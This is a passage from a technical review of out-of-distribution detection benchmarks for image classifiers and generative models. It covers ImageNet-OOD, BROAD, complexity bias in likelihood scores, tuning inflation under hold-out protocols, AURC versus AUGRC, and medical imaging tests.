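The 17 tests with synthetic images, such as plain black rectangles, that Müller and Hein used also come from this audit. Detectors that did well on natural images often did badly on these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, while a cosine similarity score failed several on only seven. With one ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image. A camera fault could produce such images, but testing on the usual OOD photo sets would not reveal this failure.

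### New classes without a new style

Most of NINCO's photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's, so detectors may respond to differences in how people took or collected the photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate semantic shift in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21k, which has the same collection process as ImageNet-1k.

They started by removing the 1,000 ID classes and all broader and narrower terms. "Frozen dessert", for example, can include ice cream, an ID class. They also removed all living things, because the word hierarchy behind ImageNet handles them inconsistently. Its "herbivore" category contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy doesn't link the two terms. Next, they removed classes that lie too close to the ID classes in the hierarchy. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles,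 and for that classifier a cat would be an unusual animal rather than a new class.

The researchers spent 20 hours choosing among the remaining classes by hand and dropping those that look like ID classes, such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins. They then removed mislabelled images in a final six-hour review. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Because of these choices, ImageNet-OOD contains no fur seals or cat-faced spiders, so it leaves out the fine distinctions between species that NINCO shows to be among the hardest. If one person did the final review, they had less than a second per image, so some images may still contain known objects in the background.

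Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. In the last column, the ID images come from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
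|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses that lead on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by as much as one point. Every value in the last column is below 50%, which means that the detectors usually rank a drawing of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one, though MSP makes this mistake least often.

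Energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R images better than ImageNet-OOD images even when both were at similar distances from ImageNet-1k. The researchers controlled for distance because ImageNet-R might simply look less like ImageNet than ImageNet-OOD does. They measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1k neighbour, using features from a network trained without labels on other photographs, and divided each set into 100 groups by distance.

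The researchers illustrate the effect with a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly, and its scores under MSP and three newer detectors were all higher than those of 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. They then zoomed in on the bird. The predicted class stayed the same, and the MSP was still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score was now higher than for only 83.7% of them, the ViM score for 61.6% and the ReAct score for 61.4%. For these three detectors, a threshold midway between the scores before and after zooming would reject the zoomed picture, even though the classifier labels it correctly.

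Another check uses networks with random weights, which have no training distribution and so should give an AUROC of about 50% for any pair of datasets. With five such networks, the detectors rated blurred ImageNet images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%. Image statistics alone can therefore make a detector appear to detect OOD inputs on some test sets, though this doesn't prove that a trained network relies on the same statistics.

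MSP did best when Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as the ones to reject, even though sensitivity to covariate shift may be useful if the classifier makes more mistakes on altered images. With ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD combined, MSP's AUROC was 76.1%, compared with 68.9% for MaxLogit and 66.4% for energy. They also found that MaxLogit's small advantage in detecting new classes came from ranking misclassified ID images higher, which makes errors harder to catch, rather than from ranking OOD images lower.

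### Images chosen because they are hard

ImageNet-O was meant to make OOD tests harder. It consists of 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k, chosen because a ResNet-50 wrongly gave them high confidence, so it concentrates on that network's particular mistakes. Galil and colleagues tested 525 classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst. That result reflects how the images were chosen more than how good ResNet-50 is in general.

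Their own graded tests avoid this bias by ranking the OOD classes by confidence separately for each classifier. The ranking uses 150 images of each class, and the tests use another 50. A window of 1,000 classes slides along the ranked list, and eleven of its positions, from the easiest to the hardest, give levels 0 to 10.

Testing at several levels reveals differences that a single test would hide. Distillation's advantage over other training methods disappeared at levels 0 to 3, where pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more. For the best classifier, a large ViT, switching from MSP to ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but for some other networks ODIN's benefit shrank at higher levels.

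No network can benefit from images chosen to be hard for a competitor. But each network's AUROC at level 10 is measured on its own worst cases, so two such AUROCs do not compare the networks on a shared task.

The NINCO audit found contamination in 38.2% of images, and these images probably aren't spread evenly over the levels. Galil and colleagues removed broader and narrower terms, duplicates and parts of known objects, but the audit still found classes such as orange trees, whose pictures show oranges. A good classifier gives such pictures high confidence, so sorting by confidence pushes these classes towards the hardest levels. Detection at level 10 was close to chance for all 525 classifiers. A perfect detector would also score 50% on a set containing only ID objects, so some of the apparent failures at that level may be correct recognition.

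### A wider range of shifts

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) argues that testing only on new classes encourages detectors that work only on new classes. Its benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet-1k as ID data and twelve datasets covering five types of shift: new classes, images altered to fool a classifier (adversarial attacks), images from generative models, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs with several known objects. The table gives AUROCs with a ViT.

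| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| MaxLogit | 95.3% | 59.7% | 66.1% | 83.6% | 71.6% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% |

Mahalanobis with all layers is the best of these detectors on attacks, synthetic images and corruptions, but it is much worse than guessing on photographs with several objects. As a control for the last column, the researchers collected photographs from the same source that show only one of the chosen ImageNet classes. Detection on this set was close to chance, so the poor result comes from having several objects in a photograph, not from a difference between photo collections.

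The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. Averaged over the five types, last-layer Mahalanobis was the best single detector with the ViT but the third worst with a ResNet-50. MSP's AUROC for new classes was 90.6% with the ViT and 67.3% with the ResNet-50. Part of that gap is probably a selection effect, because ImageNet-O is one of the three new-class datasets.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to several detectors' scores on correctly classified ImageNet images. This method treats an input as suspicious if its combination of scores is unusual, even when each score is normal by itself. With the ViT, the method raised the average AUROC to 84.4%, from 77.6% for the best single detector. With the ResNet-50, the best version gained only 1.9 points.

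BROAD and NINCO use conflicting definitions of which images a detector should flag. NINCO counts an image as OOD only if it contains no known object, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat is ID. In BROAD, a detector should flag the same photograph because no single label is correct. A detector therefore can't do well on such images in both benchmarks.

### When simple images look familiar

The complexity of a single image can affect detection, as well as the number of classes in the dataset and the similarity between them. The clearest evidence for the effect of image complexity comes from generative models, which learn a probability density p(x) over images and need no class labels. A simple OOD detector would reject any image with a low density.

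Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that using low density to detect out-of-distribution images can fail badly. They trained Glow, an invertible network that turns images into random noise and back, on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher density. The average was 3.39 for the training images, 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for SVHN's house numbers, which were not in the training data. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits per image.

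The problem also appeared in two other types of generative model and with other datasets. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN than to ImageNet, and did the same by a smaller margin for both CIFAR sets. The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

A model can assign high densities to OOD images with little variation because they lie near the centre of its distribution. Suppose a model treats each of 3,072 pixel values as an independent standard normal variable. The density is highest for a flat grey image, where every value is zero. But the model would almost never generate an image like that, because its samples have a squared distance from zero of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly found that, for a restricted type of Glow, the mean and variance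 of the data help explain the difference in density between in-distribution and OOD images.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed rejecting images whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This would catch a flat grey image, whose density is unusually high, but not OOD images with average densities.

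### Correcting for compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, linked the problem to image complexity. They started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. A CIFAR-10 model assigned the images a higher density at each step. They then estimated each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between this size and log-density was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed file size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the model did.

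Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

−log₂ p(x) is also per dimension, and a higher S means the image is more likely to be OOD. The score compares the trained model with a general-purpose compressor. The model should encode images like its training data in far fewer bits than the compressor does, but its advantage should be smaller on other images.

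For example, suppose the compressor uses 4.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.6 for a house number. Subtracting these from the Glow averages of 3.46 and 2.39 gives scores of −1.04 and −0.21. The house number now counts as the more unusual image, although its density is still higher.

The table gives AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction. PixelCNN++ predicts an image one pixel at a time.

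| OOD set | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |

The correction works best when the OOD images are much simpler than the training images. CIFAR-100 is similar in complexity to CIFAR-10, and PixelCNN++ still distinguishes the two at close to chance even with the correction. A benchmark of digits and house numbers would therefore greatly overstate how well the corrected score detects new classes.

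### Newer evidence on complexity bias

Later generative models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and traced it to the steps with little noise. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found it in scores used to detect whether a model has memorised an image, and divided those scores by the image's JPEG size to compensate.

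*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) provides evidence that the bias toward simple images doesn't depend on having such images in the training data. Three families of model all gave their lowest density to the same complex CIFAR-10 training image. After training on that image alone, Glow and the pixel-by-pixel model iGPT still gave higher densities to many simple images they had never seen than to the training image.

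*The Signal in the Noise* tested how closely OOD scores track an image's PNG file size. The researchers trained a continuous normalising flow, which transforms noise into images gradually and reversibly, on CIFAR-10. They then plotted each score against PNG size for CIFAR-10 test images and fitted a curve. Density, the typicality score and DoSE, which combines several statistics from the model, were all strongly related to PNG size. Because all of these images are in-distribution, the pattern can't come from a difference between datasets.

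Their own detector, SITN, converts an image back into noise and, instead of using density, checks whether the resulting 3,072 numbers look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One test examines the overall distribution of the values, and another checks for regular patterns among them. The score is the more anomalous of the two results. The table compares AUROCs.

| ID set | OOD set | Density | Corrected by PNG size | Typicality | SITN |
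|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 7.7% | 65.6% | 98.6% |

The PNG correction made detection worse in three of the five cases. With CelebA as ID data, the flow usually saved fewer bits over PNG on faces than on the OOD images, but the correction works only if it saves more on faces. The original tests couldn't have revealed this because they used only CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) as training data.

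SITN's scores showed no strong relationship with PNG size. But when an image has large patches of constant background, they remain visible in the noise and SITN flags the image as OOD, even if it comes from CIFAR-10.

Resizing can create a difference in complexity where the original photographs had none. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a test of DiffPath, a diffusion-based detector, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC was 99.9% when the testers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the CelebA faces, but 50.2% when they shrank the faces instead, so the detector had apparently been separating blurred pictures from sharp ones.

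### Simplicity bias in classifiers

"Simplicity bias" can also mean a classifier's tendency to rely on features that are easy to learn and overlook the rest of the scene. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean. Only the dog belongs to an in-distribution (ID) class. An ordinary classifier focused on the dog and made its prediction with 52.9% confidence.

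OCO divides an image's features among six "slots", each meant to capture one object or part of the scene, and predicts a class for every slot. It then checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images and chooses a scoring rule accordingly. This lowered the confidence for the dog-and-shark picture to 20.8%. Under NINCO's definition, lowering the confidence would be a mistake, since the picture contains a known object.

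With a ViT, OCO had the highest AUROC of the ten detectors tested on both near-OOD sets, at 73.2% on SSB-hard and 81.8% on NINCO. With DINOv2 features, OCO scored 72.1% on SSB-hard, below the 76.2% of OODD, a detector that gathers examples of OOD features during the test. Contamination would limit even a perfect detector to about 79% on SSB-hard, so there may be little room for improvement over OODD's score.

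Dai and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on ImageNet-200. Training the slots to reconstruct the image's features lowered the average FPR95 from 36.0% to 30.7%. Adding the co-occurrence scores, which use information about which objects appear together, lowered it further to 28.2%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the change in training.

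## Experiments on the test protocol

A detector's measured performance also depends on the test protocol, even when no OOD image contains an object from a known class. Researchers must decide which OOD examples the detector may see before the test, how to count the classifier's own errors, and how to average results over several OOD datasets. A choice that has little effect on CIFAR-10 may determine how detectors rank on ImageNet.

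### Testing on a third dataset

Some detectors have settings that researchers tune on OOD examples, such as ODIN's temperature and the size of its perturbation. If those examples come from the dataset later used for the test, a good result may show only that the detector can recognise that dataset. To avoid this, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets:

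1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on the first dataset.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings that best separate held-out images of the first dataset from images of a second.
3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new images of the first dataset from images of a third, which it has never seen.
4. Repeat this for every compatible choice of datasets and average the accuracies.

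For example, to test MSP with CIFAR-10 as the first dataset, a researcher could find the threshold that best separates CIFAR-10 images from MNIST digits, then apply it to a mix of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images. Each test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Shafaei and colleagues used six ID datasets, ranging from MNIST, with 784 pixel values per image, to STL10, a ten-class set of 96 × 96 colour photographs with 27,648 values each. They ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets. A network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third. A later version of the paper, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, compares these results with ordinary two-dataset tests on 46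 pairs. The methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset tended to lose the most accuracy on the third.

All the methods were much less accurate on large images than on small ones. The method based on the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, was nearly perfect on MNIST but got worse quickly on more complex datasets. Distance to the nearest training images, measured on raw pixels, matched or beat the other methods on small images but did little better than guessing on large ones. ODIN did best on the large images, but average accuracies were only 60% to 78%. These 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they don't cover the Mahalanobis score or most of the other detectors in current benchmarks.

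Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes, a rough measure of diversity, affected accuracy more than the number of pixels. Most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size. Nearest-neighbour distance did better on STL10 than on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images but 200 classes. Shafaei and colleagues describe diversity as the only difference between the two CIFAR datasets, but CIFAR-100 also has far fewer training images per class, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of diversity.

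OD-test accuracies aren't comparable with AUROCs, because they depend on a threshold chosen with one OOD dataset and applied to another. Suppose every ID image scores at least 0.9 and random noise scores below 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 separates them perfectly. If the images in the second OOD dataset score between 0.7 and 0.8, the detector accepts them all and its accuracy is 50%, even though its AUROC is 100%. A low OD-test accuracy can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, even if the detector ranks the images well.

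### How much of a tuned detector's gain survives

Lee and Kang ran a similar test on newer networks, using AUROC so that the threshold plays no part. They split the ID test images and each OOD dataset into two halves, one for fitting the detector and one for testing it. For each OOD dataset t, they fitted the same kind of detector in two ways. The usual fit uses the first half of t. The hold-out fit uses the first halves of the other OOD datasets and nothing from t. Both fits use the same ID images, and both detectors face the same test images. With w(t) for the AUROC of the usual fit and h(t) for that of the hold-out fit,

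inflation = average over t of [w(t) − h(t)]

Inflation is the part of the AUROC that comes from having seen the target dataset. Testing on new images from the same dataset, the usual safeguard against overfitting, can't detect this inflation.

Lee and Kang compared fits of increasing flexibility against VarRatio, which has nothing to tune. The smallest fit tunes one constant, α, in the score min_c d_c(x) − α Var_c d_c(x). The next uses 13 summary measurements, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest uses the network's whole feature vector. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 network designs, with inflation in points.

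| Fit | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 0 | 80.84% | 80.84% | 0 |
| One constant, tuned on the target dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 0.52 | 82.28% | 80.75% | 1.53 |
| One constant, tuned on a designated dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | −0.02 | 80.74% | 80.73% | 0.01 |
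| 13 measurements, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 1.94 | 85.23% | 80.42% | 4.80 |
| 13 measurements, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 3.53 | 87.62% | 79.77% | 7.85 |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 7.26 | 94.51% | 74.70% | 19.82 |

Under the usual protocol, the linear fit on all features looks nearly perfect on ImageNet and beats VarRatio by almost 10 points. Under the hold-out protocol, which tests the fit on datasets it hasn't seen, its lead is 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it leads by almost 14 points under the usual protocol but trails by 6 under the hold-out one. The difference between protocols is even larger in FPR95. On ImageNet, the fit accepts 5% of OOD images under the usual protocol and 35% under the hold-out one. On CIFAR-100, it accepts 26% and 80%, while VarRatio accepts 73%.

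The OpenOOD benchmark designates OpenImage-O as the OOD tuning dataset for ImageNet and TinyImageNet as the one for CIFAR-100. Tuning the single constant on the designated dataset did not inflate the result. These datasets are also among the test sets, so this check isn't fully independent, but even tuning on each target dataset inflated the result by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. The constant also improved little on VarRatio, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-100.

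Some older results may be inflated in this way. The full Mahalanobis detector of 2018 learned one weight per network layer from ID and OOD images, with separate weights for each OOD dataset. Its AUROC of 99.1% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers could therefore be too high, though probably only slightly, because so few weights were fitted.

### What the fits learn

Inflation depended more on whether the input shows which classes an image resembles than on the number of fitted parameters. With the 13 measurements as input, increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 raised inflation on ImageNet only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain most of the inflation.

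Suppose a network has three classes, dog, fence and daisy, and a photograph of a dog lies at distances 1, 8 and 8 from the three class means. The textures in one OOD dataset look a little like fences and lie at distances 8, 4 and 8. The plants in another lie at 8, 8 and 4. A detector fitted on the textures can learn that images resembling fences are likely to be OOD, which doesn't help it detect the plants. It will also reject real fences, but with a thousand classes this has little effect on overall performance. If the researchers sort each image's distances before fitting, the images in both OOD datasets have distances 4, 8 and 8, while the dog still has 1, 8 and 8. The detector can then learn only that OOD images lie farther from their nearest class mean, which is true of both datasets.

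Lee and Kang made this comparison on real networks. They fitted the same linear method twice, once to each image's sorted distances from all the class means and once to the unsorted distances. Sorting lowered inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and it lowered inflation for all 17 networks.

For a linear fit, they also derived a formula for the effect. Let Δₜ be the displacement from the mean of the ID data to the mean of OOD dataset t, scaled by the covariance. A fit that has seen t can point straight along Δₜ. A fit that has seen only the other datasets points along their average displacement, at an angle θₜ to Δₜ. The usual fit then separates the two groups by ‖Δₜ‖ standard deviations and the hold-out fit by ‖Δₜ‖ cos θₜ, so the loss is

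‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

For example, a separation of 2 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of 92%. On ImageNet, the cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. At that separation, these cosines would give AUROCs of 90% and 72%, respectively, on an unseen dataset. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same covariance, and it applies to neural network fits only by analogy.

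### Why the larger loss on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret

Inflation was roughly two to three times as large on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet for most of the fits. It would be surprising if complexity caused this difference, because CIFAR-100 has fewer classes and smaller images. The two experiments also used different networks and OOD datasets, which may explain it.

The ImageNet networks were public checkpoints, some pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas Lee and Kang trained the CIFAR-100 networks themselves. Even within ImageNet, inflation with unsorted distances varied widely by network, from 3.8 points for ConvNeXtV2-B to 15.3 for one of the two ResNet-50s. ResNet-18, the only design in both experiments, had inflation of 9.8 points on ImageNet and 13.8 on CIFAR-100. This 4-point difference is less than half the 8.5-point difference between the averages for the two datasets.

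All five OOD datasets for ImageNet consist of photographs, while the six for CIFAR-100 also include handwritten digits. There is little reason to expect a fit on photographs to work on digits. When the hold-out fit used four other datasets, the average cosine for unsorted distances was 0.44 on ImageNet and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 test sets seem to have less in common with one another. Adding OOD datasets to the fit reduced inflation on both benchmarks, and inflation was still falling when there were no more datasets to add. Isolating the effect of the ID dataset would require training the networks for both benchmarks in the same way and using the same OOD images.

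### Confident errors in AURC and AUGRC

In error detection, the choice of metric can reverse a ranking without any tuning. AURC counts errors as a share of the accepted inputs and AUGRC as a share of all inputs, and Traub and colleagues show how much a single error adds to each. With N predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank r adds

(1/N) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N) to AURC

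(N − r + 1) / N² to AUGRC

An error's contribution to AUGRC falls steadily with its rank, but its contribution to AURC is very large at the first few ranks. Suppose two detectors rank 20 predictions, three of which are wrong.

| Detector | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 66.7% | 5.75% | 18.8% |
| B | 12, 13, 14 | 64.7% | 6.00% | 7.4% |

Detector A ranks the predictions slightly better, and its AUGRC is slightly lower. But B is more than twice as good by AURC, because A assigns high confidence to one error. B is sometimes the better choice, since a user who accepts only the most confident half of the predictions gets one error in ten from A and none from B. Traub and colleagues accept this error rate as a measure at a fixed threshold, but object to averaging it over all thresholds.

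A similar reversal occurred on CIFAR-10. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate than the averaged dropout predictions, and its abstain score ranked errors better than their entropy did, but the entropy had the better AURC. The difference was caused by a few of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors, which it made with very high confidence on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

Wrong labels in the test data can therefore distort AURC, especially on easy datasets. In a test set of 10,000 images, one error at the top of the confidence ranking adds about 0.1 percentage points to AURC, which is about a sixth of MSP's AURC on CIFAR-10 (0.56%) but a seventieth of its AURC on CIFAR-100 (7.0%). The same error adds 0.01 percentage points to AUGRC.

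Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on the six datasets of the FD-Shifts benchmark. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers abstain score moved from eighth to third.

### Should misclassified inputs count as in-distribution?

An OOD test normally counts every ID image as one the detector should accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong, because the image still belongs to a known class. But accepting a misclassified image gives the user a wrong answer, so some researchers count it as one the detector should reject.

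Krumpl and colleagues measured separate AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified ImageNet images, and their results show how much this choice matters. The approximate figures below combine these AUROCs at a classifier accuracy of 76%. The last column assumes equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

| Detector | Errors count as ID | Errors left out | Errors count as inputs to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
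| MSP | 85.2% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| KNN | 87.9% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 82.0% |

Under the usual rule, GRAM is the best of the three methods and MSP is the worst. Their ranks swap when the detector should reject errors.

The rule matters much less when the classifier makes few errors. If accuracy were 99% and the detectors separated each group as well as before, MSP would have an AUROC of 90.5% under the usual rule and beat GRAM. MSP would fall behind GRAM if accuracy dropped below about 95%. A harder ID dataset can therefore change the ranking just by causing more misclassifications. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a robust detector should do well on both groups, and reporting the two figures separately avoids the need to choose a rule.

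### Averaging over easy OOD datasets

The test on 16 small dataset pairs showed that rankings vary from one pair to another, so the choice of pairs can change which detector has the higher average. Suppose one detector leads another by 10 AUROC points on a hard OOD dataset and trails it by 2 points on each easy one. Its average is higher with four easy datasets but lower with six.

Lee and Kang's results for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much the weighting matters. Mahalanobis++ beat MSP on all three far-OOD datasets, by 18 points on textures, but did worse than MSP on both near-OOD datasets. The same five pairs of AUROCs give these averages.

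| Weighting | MSP | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset counts equally | 81.1% | 84.9% |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD groups count equally | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Each image counts equally | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| Near-OOD datasets only | 76.0% | 72.3% |

Mahalanobis++ has a higher average than MSP in the first two rows and a lower one in the last two. When every image counts equally, SSB-hard gets 56% of the weight because it has 49,000 images, many of which may contain known objects. On CIFAR-100, where four of the six OOD datasets are far-OOD, weighting the near-OOD and far-OOD groups equally cuts VarRatio's lead over KNN from 1.4 points to 0.7.

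Easy OOD datasets can also influence the ranking more than hard ones, because detectors differ more on them. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD datasets, on which all the detectors struggled, the pairing of training method and detector accounted for 33% of the variance in AUROC, up from 21%.

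## Tests on medical, ecological and driving data

Hospitals and marine laboratories need detectors that work on their own images, which may have only a few classes that differ in small details. For medical images, good results on ImageNet mostly don't predict good results. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) ran 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks and on ImageNet-1k. For near-OOD inputs, the rank correlation between the detectors' ImageNet AUROCs and their average medical AUROCs was −0.47, so detectors that ranked high on ImageNet tended to rank low on medical images.

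### Three medical tasks

In the histology task, the network labels 50 × 50 pixel crops of stained tumour tissue as dividing cells, look-alikes or neither. In the surgery task, it identifies which of six instruments, if any, appears in a frame from a gallbladder operation. In the third task, it distinguishes brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. The near-OOD images show other tumour types, other instruments and operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. They also include CT scans instead of MRI. The benchmark uses 14 datasets in total.

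The table gives near-OOD AUROCs. Residual measures how far an image's features extend in directions where the training features hardly vary. The full Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers of the network.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k | Histology | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4% | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% |
| ASH | 79.6% | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% |
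| MSP | 76.0% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 55.4% | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Mahalanobis, full | 54.5% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Residual | 48.4% | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% |

On the medical average, SCALE and ASH, the two best detectors on ImageNet, came 10th and 12th, while Residual, which was last on ImageNet, came third. The in-distribution test sets contain only 181 to 427 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but many of these gaps are much larger.

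Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores did better because medical images vary less than natural ones and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features more compact. The standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 in the histology and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. The researchers did not test this explanation and leave the exact cause open.

Having few classes also limits the information in the softmax. With two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, and both depend only on the difference between the two logits. Any score that rises with the larger probability therefore ranks the images in the same order. On the brain scans, MSP, the entropy score GEN and MSP with a learned temperature had identical AUROC.

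In the surgery task, the network was also more confident about some unfamiliar instruments than about familiar ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. MSP had an AUROC of 35% on these images, compared with 95% for last-layer Mahalanobis. KNN also uses features but reached only 41%, because the robotic instruments' features lay close to those of graspers. Mahalanobis and Residual probably did better because they emphasise directions in which the training features hardly vary.

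The choice of detectors may explain part of the reversal. The 24 tested don't include Mahalanobis++, the version with normalised features, so the comparison probably understates how well distance scores can do on natural images.

### New scanners and new tumours

The histology data make it possible to separate changes in appearance from changes in content. Two of the test sets show the same tumour type as the training data but come from different scanners. Two others come from the same scanner and institute as the training data but show different tumour types, and five differ in both tumour type and imaging conditions. The table gives the average AUROC for each group.

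| Detector | New scanner only | New tumour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, full | 99.2% | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Residual | 60.3% | 59.7% | 68.2% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| ASH | 53.9% | 57.2% | 55.6% |
| MSP | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.5% |

The full Mahalanobis detector detects changes of scanner or stain almost perfectly but does much worse when only the tumour changes. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its top ranking may therefore be misleading. The detector uses early network layers, which respond to colours and edges. Fitting its layer weights on OOD images may also explain some of its lead.

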